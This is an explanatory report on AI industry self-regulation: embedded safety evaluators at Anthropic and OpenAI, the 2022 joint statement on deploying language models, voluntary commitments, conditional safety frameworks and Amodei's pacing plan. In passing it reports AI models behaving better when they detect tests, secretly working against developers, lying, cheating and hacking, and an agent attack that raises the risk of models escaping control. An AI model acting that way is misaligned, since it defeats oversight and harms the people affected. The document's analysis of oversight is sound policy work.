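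Anthropic said that its tests placed models in difficult, simulated situations, often over long conversations, and did not reflect ordinary use. Researchers can design these situations in so many ways that no single team can explore them all, which is a good reason for rivals to share their findings. It is also a reason not to treat the results as a ranking, because a team may have learned from its own models which scenarios to try.

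The larger limitation is that both companies tested models already on sale. Neither learned how the other trained its models, what it did with unreleased ones, or whether it had cut its testing to meet a deadline. A company is unlikely to show a competitor any of this. The arrangements both companies announced in 2026 give outside organizations the job of checking these things.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

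An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer's models and processes. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to having embedded evaluators and asked governments to require the same of other leading developers. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei considers this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable.

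The Hugging Face incident is the best argument for embedded evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests on a finished model couldn't have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company long before its release. The danger also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to bad behaviour, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. Models can also increasingly detect tests, so they may behave better in a test than elsewhere.

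On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact sensitive information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

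Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how this worked in practice. It examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removals and to describe which important evidence it couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

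Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is sensible, but it shows why it is hard to use assessors to build trust between competitors. The developers who most need to know what Anthropic is doing are also the ones it least wants to inform, so they have to accept METR's conclusions largely on trust. They may find this easier if they have let METR into their own offices and seen how it works, as OpenAI soon agreed to do.

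### OpenAI's first phase

According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Sam Altman matched Anthropic's pledge on 12 September. Ten days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

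| Assessor | What it examines | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks and safety practices | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; limits on talking to staff and publishing what they say |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
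| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | The first phase covers that run only |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; no publishing of results on internal-only models |

These assessors will see things that outsiders normally don't. Apollo gets selected unreleased models, versions saved partway through training, and records of suspicious behaviour. METR can choose its own priorities within the training run it is examining. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the nonprofit's staff can read the unedited reasoning that models produce before they answer, including from at least one model OpenAI uses only internally.

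Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to that of an OpenAI employee. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo has to inform OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. Critics interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that access was too limited across the whole scheme. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots," but that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to them and none could read the company's internal messages.

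Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule can help keep out errors, since an employee may be mistaken or may describe only part of a project. But if an employee reveals that a team skipped a safety test and left no record of it, OpenAI can stop Apollo from reporting this by refusing to confirm it. Apollo may then say that OpenAI refused and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers would know that information was missing but not what it was.

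OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. If each round gives assessors more access than the last, this would resemble the gradual approach that Askell and colleagues recommended. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise of employee-like access "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back."

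The sequence is a fair test of Amodei's race to the top. Anthropic publicly adopted a specific practice, and its main rival, OpenAI, promised to do the same within weeks and did part of it within about two months. The Hugging Face incident had also put OpenAI under pressure, so Anthropic's example doesn't fully explain OpenAI's response. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of assessors and the fact that it invited them voluntarily, but concludes that the scheme does not meet Altman's commitment.

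### The White House Accord

OpenAI presented the four agreements as fulfilling a different promise, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Companies made this promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that developers signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that OpenAI has kept it.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. This pledge asks for much less than Amodei's did, because a firm that visited once a year and checked a company's paperwork could count as an external auditor, while an embedded evaluator is supposed to be there all the time. The Accord's advantage is that it covers all six companies. A developer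 that worries about exposing its weaknesses while its competitors hide theirs has less to fear if all of them have auditors, although they may not all choose equally demanding ones.

### Whether an assessor chosen by the developer is independent

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the people it would be assessing. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw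 from the audit.

This matters even if nobody is dishonest. In the earlier calculation, a strict assessor passes 30% of careless companies, and its approval raises a rival's confidence from 60% to 83%. If friendship or the hope of being invited back makes the assessor so lenient that it passes 90% of them, its approval raises that confidence only to 61%, which is below the two-thirds the rival needs to cooperate. A careful developer has its own reason to want a strict assessor, because a lenient one's approval barely distinguishes it from a careless competitor.

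Companies and assessors have introduced several safeguards for assessors' independence. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that hold shares in the company they assess. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. OpenAI must approve each of Transluce's embedded staff, which lets it screen for conflicts but also lets it keep out people it doesn't like.

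Money may not be the most serious conflict of interest. An assessor that takes no fee still needs access, and its reputation may depend on having it. Goodfire's independence is hard to judge. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire said no. Refusing that much money suggests some independence, but Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Such work could well make OpenAI's models safer, but competitors shouldn't count it as an audit.

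The right to report interference is probably the strongest of the safeguards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the freedom to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Rivals can then treat a long list of refusals as evidence in itself. METR's report on Anthropic shows that an assessor will use this right when the answer embarrasses its host.

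Transluce will also give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, whose chair doesn't sit on the company's board. Transluce can appeal to the committee if it disagrees with the company about access or redactions. This helps with disputes inside OpenAI but does less for a competitor, who can't see the complete findings and would have to trust the committee as well as the assessor.

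Even with these safeguards, a developer can end the arrangement or choose a more agreeable assessor next time. Using several assessors reduces this danger, since a lenient report looks odd beside a critical one on the same subject, but the same developer still picks them all. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues argued that private audits should complement government regulation, not replace it. One of their options was an independent auditor, backed by the power of government, that a company could not dismiss for being too strict. Amodei moved in that direction in November 2026, when he included auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for a future law on advanced AI.

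## The 2022 joint statement on deploying language models

By 2022, several companies were selling access to language models, and each could see how its competitors treated customers. Three of these companies tried to write down what a careful provider should do.

### Three companies selling access to language models

In June 2020, OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its models through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software, such as a tool for writing advertisements, sends text to the model over the internet and gets text back. The customer never gets a copy of the model, and the provider can see what the software sends, limit how much it sends, or cut off its access. Cohere, a Canadian company, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli one, sold access to their own models in the same way.

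OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, published on 3 March 2022, described two years of experience with the company's API. OpenAI had prepared mainly for disinformation campaigns, but it had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. The eight authors, who included Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger, both among the lead authors on the 2020 report on verifiable claims, wrote that they were discussing many of these issues with other companies that deployed language models.

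The joint statement followed on 2 June. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) calls the recommendations "preliminary" and applicable to any organization that develops or deploys large language models. The three companies based them on their experience with APIs but hoped they would also help others, including developers that publish their models for anyone to download. The recommendations only partly suit those developers, who can test their models and publish rules for using them but can't limit or monitor what people do with downloaded copies.

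### What the companies recommended

The three companies made seven recommendations under three headings. Under "Prohibit misuse", they recommended publishing rules that forbid material harm, such as spam, fraud and astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign). They said the rules should also identify areas that need extra scrutiny and ban high-risk uses such as classifying people by protected characteristics. A company can write such rules in a few pages, and anyone can read them to check that they follow the recommendation.

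Enforcing the rules takes more work than writing them. The companies suggested limits on how fast customers can use a model, content filters, approval of applications before they go live, and monitoring for unusual activity. An outsider can open an account and try to break the rules, but this shows only whether the provider caught that attempt. Even the provider may not know how much misuse it misses. OpenAI had admitted in March that it took longer to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them.

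The second heading, "Mitigate unintentional harm", covers faults in the models. A provider should evaluate its models comprehensively, reduce bias in their training text, and use techniques such as learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide further training. Outsiders can test how a model behaves through the API, but they usually can't inspect its training text. They also have no agreed way to tell whether an evaluation was comprehensive, so two providers could both report a comprehensive evaluation after testing for quite different things. OpenAI had complained in March that existing tests were often too narrow, measuring only gender bias about occupations, for example, or too broad, lumping everything together as "toxicity".

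A provider should also document known weaknesses, such as bias or a tendency to write insecure code, and give safety advice for particular models and uses. Outsiders can compare this documentation with the faults they find, but if a fault is missing from it, they can't easily show that the provider knew about it.

One recommendation under the last heading, "Thoughtfully collaborate with stakeholders", is to build teams with diverse backgrounds and seek broad input. A company can publish figures on its staff and a list of the people it consulted, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether the advice changed anything.

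The joint statement also recommends that providers publish what they learn about safety and misuse. In its March post, OpenAI reported that it had limited the length of its models' output because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles. A pilot study then found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules. A competitor that read this could avoid spending time on a similar limit.

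The seventh recommendation is to treat all workers in the language model supply chain with respect. Providers should have high standards for the working conditions of people who review model outputs in-house, and should hold outside suppliers to "well-specified standards", such as letting workers opt out of a given task. A provider would have to write these standards into its contracts and check that suppliers followed them, and outsiders rarely see the contracts or the workplaces.

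Some of the recommendations were already in each company's interest. OpenAI reported that developers overwhelmingly preferred its InstructGPT models, which it had trained with human feedback, to the original GPT-3. A company that gains customers this way doesn't need its rivals' cooperation. But reviewing every application slows down paying customers, documenting a model's weaknesses helps rivals win customers, and better conditions for data workers raise costs. A joint promise could matter most for these recommendations, but outsiders can't easily check enforcement or working conditions.

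### Support from companies that didn't sign

Five outside endorsements accompanied the statement, three of them from developers. Anthropic called the practices "an important step" in reducing the harms of language models, Google called the statement a thoughtful step, and Microsoft welcomed "this and other efforts". The signatories had asked other providers to adopt the recommendations, but none of the three said it would follow them, so the endorsements were a modest result. They gave a rival little reason to expect different behaviour from Google or Microsoft, both far richer than the three signatories.

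John Bansemer of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research centre, also welcomed the principles. CSET described this on its website as support for the statement.

The fifth endorser, Percy Liang, directs Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. He commended the companies for taking a first step, but said much work remained and more people from universities, industry and civil society needed to take part. In his view, developers shouldn't judge norms only by their content, because "the legitimacy of the process" also matters. He referred to a blog post from the previous month in which he and colleagues had proposed a review board to help decide how developers should release such models.

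Liang's criticism applies even if all seven recommendations are sensible. The three companies that wrote them would also have to follow them, and might leave out anything they found too expensive. Data labellers and people harmed by biased outputs had no formal part in approving the text. But three companies can agree on a page of recommendations much faster than a representative board can, and the market was growing quickly.

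Some press coverage was uncritical. In *Best Practices for Large Language Models 2022* (2022), the translation-industry publication Slator listed the recommendations and repeated the companies' promise to keep updating them, but didn't ask how anyone would know whether the companies followed them.

### What the companies left out

The companies recommended "comprehensive model evaluation" but set no threshold for stopping a release. They also recommended monitoring customers for unusual activity. They named nobody to monitor the providers, who would face no penalty for ignoring the recommendations. The companies promised to update the text but didn't set a date.

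The statement's vagueness is surprising because OpenAI's policy team had spent years studying the problems with vague agreements and claims that nobody can check. By the standard of the 2020 report, a recommendation to "build systems and infrastructure to enforce usage guidelines" is hard to falsify, since almost any provider has some such system. A commitment to "review every new application within five working days and publish the number rejected each quarter" would be easier to check.

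The missing thresholds are easier to excuse than the missing revision date. The companies called the recommendations a first step, and competitors probably need a shared list of topics before they can agree on numbers. A strict threshold set in June 2022 might also have been a bad one, given OpenAI's doubts about the available tests. A revision date would have had no downside and would have obliged the companies to return to the subject.

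The companies don't seem to have revisited the statement together. OpenAI's web page still carried the 2022 text in August 2026. AI21 Labs' own copy of the introduction, *Best practices for deploying language models*, also kept the original wording, including the line that the companies expected the recommendations "to change significantly over time". Each company kept changing its own policies, but a rival could no longer tell from the joint text what the others considered good practice.

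### Approving applications before they go live

OpenAI soon dropped one of the enforcement measures in the statement, the review of proposed uses of its models. In March 2022, people still needed the company's approval before offering a finished application to the public. OpenAI had just ended the waiting list for its API, but that only let people start experimenting sooner.

OpenAI dropped its pre-launch review of developers' applications within a year. According to the change log of its usage policies, developers no longer had to register their applications as of 9 November 2022, five months after the joint statement. OpenAI would instead look for violations with a mix of automated and manual methods. On 1 March 2023, when it let developers build on the model behind ChatGPT, it listed the removal of "pre-launch review" among its recent changes and said that better automated monitoring had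 made this possible.

OpenAI didn't break the joint statement by making this change, because the companies had written only that enforcement "may include" approval before launch, and had listed monitoring too. There is also a reasonable case for the change, since a reviewer sees an application once and its maker can alter it afterward, whereas monitoring continues for as long as people use it. But monitoring can only detect harm that has begun, and a reviewer can stop a harmful application before it reaches anyone.

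To judge whether OpenAI was still cooperating, a competitor would have needed to know how much misuse each method caught. If reviewers had stopped 60 of every 100 harmful applications before launch and monitoring stopped 80 within a week, switching to monitoring would probably be an improvement, unless much of the harm happened in the first few days. If monitoring stopped only 40, the switch would have made OpenAI's service faster and cheaper but less safe. The joint statement didn't require the company to publish such figures, so competitors could reach opposite conclusions about the same change depending on how much they trusted OpenAI.

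### The data labellers in Kenya

A TIME magazine investigation in January 2023 gave new context to the recommendation on labour. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reported that about three dozen people in Kenya had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used their labels to build a filter to detect such text, and the filter later became part of ChatGPT. Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco, employed the workers.

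OpenAI's project with Sama ended before OpenAI published the joint statement in June 2022, so it did not break a promise made there. OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021 and began sending it text that November. Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early, and delivered its last labelled data in March.

OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, while the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2. Sama put their pay at $1.46 to $3.74 and said the $12.50 also had to cover overheads, benefits and supervisors. Three workers told Perrigo they were expected to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said the number was 70. All four workers Perrigo interviewed described lasting mental harm and said counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time.

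OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said its "previous understanding" was that workers could refuse any task without a penalty and that Sama limited their exposure to explicit material. The three companies used the right to refuse a task as the example in their recommendation on labour. OpenAI apparently believed that Sama already met that standard, but the workers' accounts suggest that taking a supplier's word is not enough. Perrigo could investigate only because workers talked to him and he obtained hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips.

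OpenAI knew that the work could be harmful. In a footnote to its post of 3 March 2022, it called protecting the mental health of people who label toxic text "an industry-wide challenge". A company that alone pays for shorter shifts and better counselling has higher costs than its rivals, so a common standard makes sense. The standard would need to be specific, for example a maximum number of explicit passages per shift, and somebody would have to visit the supplier to check that it was met.

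Leaving a bad supplier doesn't necessarily help its workers. When Sama cancelled the contracts, most of the workers moved to lower-paid work and lost a monthly bonus of about $70, and others lost their jobs.

### What nuclear operators and chemical companies had shown

The statement's weaknesses had already appeared in older industries. Askell and colleagues compare two American attempts at self-regulation: the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and helps operators share good practice. Citing other researchers, they report that INPO is generally considered more successful.

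Nuclear operators founded INPO in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Each disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation, which gave careful companies a selfish reason to worry about careless ones.

The results of Responsible Care were poor. In a 2000 study that Askell and colleagues cite, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies, and concluded that self-regulation is hard to achieve without explicit sanctions. In a 2013 study that Askell and colleagues also cite, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that joining had increased pollution from members' plants. Weighted by toxicity, it was about 16% higher than at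 comparable plants whose owners hadn't joined. Pollution across all the plants they studied was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase amounted to roughly four years of lost progress.

A made-up example shows how a well-meant programme can produce this result. Suppose that membership gives a company a better reputation, worth $3 million a year, and that following the programme's rules costs $5 million. A company that joins and follows the rules loses $2 million, while one that joins and ignores them gains $3 million as long as nobody checks. The programme then attracts companies that want the reputation without following the rules, and the public can't tell them from the sincere ones.

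If the programme adds an inspector who catches 60% of cheats and fines each of them $10 million, cheating brings in $3 million but costs an average of $6 million in fines. Members then lose $3 million by cheating, so they do better by following the rules. But a company can avoid the losses from both cheating and complying by staying out. Sanctions alone would therefore stop the cheating but leave a voluntary programme with no members. To keep companies in it, staying out also has to cost them more than $2 million a year, perhaps because a government inspects non-members more strictly or because customers refuse to deal with them.

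Askell and colleagues suggest that INPO may do better because it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator, which can monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions. A nuclear operator can't escape regulation by ignoring INPO, because the commission licenses every commercial reactor in the country.

The evidence that INPO succeeded is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed, because all American nuclear operators belong to INPO and researchers can't compare members with non-members as they did for chemical companies. Plants may have become safer because of INPO, because of stricter government rules after Three Mile Island, or because operators were frightened. Even so, the comparison between the two programs gives good reason to expect little from a statement without inspectors or sanctions. The 2022 statement had neither, and it had no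 membership list from which a provider could be removed.

### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 prompted governments to get involved. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have people inside and outside their companies attack their models before release, to protect the models from theft, to report on what the models could and couldn't do, and to share information about risks. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. Cohere's *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), a submission to American senators that October, describes Cohere as the only language model developer to have signed both the White House commitments and a similar Canadian code. AI21 Labs didn't sign the White House ones.

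Also in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that promotes safety research and good practice for the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had praised the 2022 statement without joining it, while Cohere and AI21 Labs, which had issued it with OpenAI, were not among the Forum's founders. The Forum set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs had recommended in 2022 that such lessons be published. Members can be franker when they share them privately, for instance about a fault that criminals could exploit, but smaller providers outside the Forum do not receive the information.

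In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI and Cohere but again not AI21 Labs, signed further commitments at a summit in Seoul. These added two things the 2022 statement lacked. Each company promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The commitments also set a deadline for publishing the companies' policies, which was the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

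| Initiative | OpenAI | Cohere | AI21 Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement, June 2022 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Signed in July | Signed in September | Didn't sign |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Founder | Not a founder | Not a founder |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Didn't sign |

The deadline had some effect. In March 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published such policies, including OpenAI and Cohere. Some signatories had therefore missed the deadline, but observers could at least tell that they had. Each company still chose its own thresholds, so one could keep its promise with a much weaker policy than another's.

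In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on their compliance with the commitments, using evidence the companies had made public. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI had the highest, 83%. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would also get a zero. Companies have good reason to keep some details of their security from thieves, but compliance that a rival can't see gives it little more reason to trust a company than no compliance would. The scores also don't show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior, because Wang and colleagues didn't measure what the companies would have done anyway. OpenAI, for example,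 already had outsiders attack its models before it signed.

Still, no one has comparable scores for the 2022 statement. The White House commitments were specific enough for researchers to turn them into a scoring scheme, but the statement's advice to "solicit broad input" would have been much harder to score.

### Common measurements and a standards body

By September 2026, OpenAI wanted more than voluntary recommendations. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the company supported mandatory national safety rules based on a model's capabilities. OpenAI would keep supporting state laws until Congress acted.

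The company was also planning a new form of self-regulation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July had called for an American organization, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful systems before their release. The proposal is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers and can fine or expel them. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to belong to the Authority, and a government agency supervises it. The Authority therefore has the features that Responsible Care lacked, and the proposal is much closer to INPO than to the 2022 statement.

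An AI version would need similar government backing, and it was unclear whether the government would provide it. In mid-September, President Trump was dismissing warnings about AI as "hoaxes". The White House Accord, which he signed two weeks later, is only voluntary.

On 21 September, shortly before Sam Altman was due to brief the UN Security Council, OpenAI published its own proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. It calls for a mechanism to make national and international standards fit together, and for "common measurements and incident reporting protocols for better collective action". Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*, presented it as a plan for tracking the risk that AI systems act against their developers' intentions, and noted that it followed talks between the US and China. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants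 the US to lead global AI standards*, OpenAI wanted the US to lead the work, which would also cover AI that improves itself.

Common measurements would fix a problem that the 2022 signatories did not address, which is how to compare incident rates between developers. Suppose one developer reports that its AI agents misbehave in 3 of every 1,000 sessions, and another reports 20 incidents per million messages. Nobody can compare these figures without knowing how many messages a session contains. If the average is 50 and each bad session contains one incident, the first developer has 60 incidents per million messages, three times as many as the second. The two would also need to agree on what counts as misbehaviour. Each could then see whether the other is becoming more or less careful.

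OpenAI also supports the Appia Foundation. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the foundation's task as making safety practices work across different organizations, legal systems and suppliers. This could let a company that builds on another company's model rely on the model developer's tests instead of repeating them.

Cohere, which had written the 2022 recommendations with OpenAI, now opposed OpenAI's plans. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September. The charge also raises questions of competition law. Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails, but he said the dispute is over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. Liang had made a milder version of this point about Cohere and its partners four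 years earlier.

Gomez's main precedent is the rating of bonds. In 1975, the American financial regulator gave official status to three rating firms and never published criteria for others to qualify. Twenty-five years later, there were still only three. The companies whose bonds they rated paid them, and the firms later gave top ratings to the subprime mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

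This is a good argument against a standards body with closed membership and assessors who depend on the companies they assess. It is a weaker argument against having any such body, since the founders could publish entry criteria and give seats to smaller developers, universities and the public. Cohere also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because expensive tests burden a small company more than they burden Google. It had told the Senate in 2023 that fear that AI threatens human existence was a convenient distraction for incumbents.

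In 2022, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs wrote joint recommendations for deploying language models, and Anthropic and Google praised them. Four years later, Anthropic and Google were working with OpenAI on the rules. OpenAI has more reason to fear carelessness from these two rivals than from any others, so an agreement among the three could do more than the 2022 statement to slow a race to the bottom. It would also give the companies left out more reason to distrust the result.

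## Delaying a system when rivals may not delay theirs

Agreeing on a standard can take years, but a developer that doubts the safety of its newest model has to decide now what to do with it. It can hold the model back and risk losing customers and researchers to rivals that release theirs. It can promise to be as careful as its rivals, which protects its position but lets them decide how careful everyone is. Or it can propose a limit for all developers and carry on until the others accept it.

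### OpenAI's forecasts before the release of GPT-4

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI looked into what a delay would achieve. The *GPT-4 System Card*, which covers the model's risks and what the company had done about them, describes this work. OpenAI was worried that the release would make other developers hurry, which would lower safety standards, spread bad practices and bring advanced AI sooner. It called this "acceleration risk".

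OpenAI recruited expert forecasters and asked how the timing of GPT-4's release, the publicity and the way the company sold the model would affect concrete signs of acceleration. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would quieter publicity than GPT-3 had received. The system card gives no figures, so readers can't tell how much the forecasters expected a delay to slow rivals.

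OpenAI had already spent eight months on safety research and testing, partly because of acceleration risk, and it didn't wait another six months. It released GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT users on 14 March 2023 and demonstrated it in a live broadcast. Microsoft announced the same day that its search engine, Bing, had been running on an early version for five weeks.

OpenAI wrote that recent releases had shown the limits of quiet publicity when a model has new abilities that anyone can easily use. It was probably referring to ChatGPT, which it had introduced in November 2022 as a "research preview" and which reached a million users within five days.

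Anthropic had a version of Claude in 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race, and released it only after ChatGPT had set one off. A company's delay slows the field only if other developers are waiting to see what it does. Few were waiting for Anthropic in 2022, but many were waiting for OpenAI in 2023, so a further six-month delay by OpenAI might have done more good. However, OpenAI would have borne all the disadvantages of that delay while sharing the benefits with everyone else.

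### Safety rules that depend on what rivals do

Most leading developers have since published safety frameworks, which describe the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a certain capability level. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all state in theirs that the requirements may depend on their competitors.

OpenAI's version, from April 2025, makes an exception if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that type of risk. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

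Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is looser than OpenAI's and has no comparable list of conditions. The company reasons that some precautions are worth much less to society if only one developer takes them, so its own adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt something similar.

In 2024, Anthropic's policy had a clause much like OpenAI's, along with a promise to stop training more capable models if the company couldn't make them safe enough. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 to say it would delay development if it thought that it was leading the race and that the risk of a catastrophe was significant. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

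The case for such clauses is strongest when the risk is misuse. Suppose a rival already sells a model that helps people make a dangerous pathogen. If a second developer holds back a similar model, it loses money and prevents almost no harm, because would-be attackers will use the first one.

Accidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, are different because each careless developer adds a danger of its own. If each poorly controlled model has an independent 5% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is 9.75%. A developer that relaxes its rules because a rival has done so therefore nearly doubles the risk.

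These clauses can also lower standards step by step, even with a condition like OpenAI's that it must stay more protective than the rival. Suppose OpenAI tests its models for 20 days and a rival releases a comparable one after five. OpenAI could cut its own testing to six days and still be more protective. If the rival then drops to three, OpenAI can drop to four. OpenAI must also judge that each change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, but a series of small cuts could each meet that condition and still add up to a meaningful increase.

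Unlike unconditional rules, conditional rules can give a self-interested rival a reason to be careful, as in the repeated games described earlier. But a threat to relax the rules works only if relaxing them would hurt the rival, and it would also hurt the public.

Statements by OpenAI's leaders are hard to reconcile with the company's own clause. Altman said at a conference in 2026 that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said the same, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

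### The pacing plan and OpenAI's halt

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that developers slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work can keep up. He calls this "pacing the frontier" and stresses that it does not mean halting training. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

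Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models of that year were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can lie, cheat and hack, so researchers can now learn from them, and he believes that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

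His plan has three steps. First, each developer gives embedded evaluators access, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Developers in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China.

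ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei argued that a country gives up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared such a limit to treaties that capped the number of missiles on each side.

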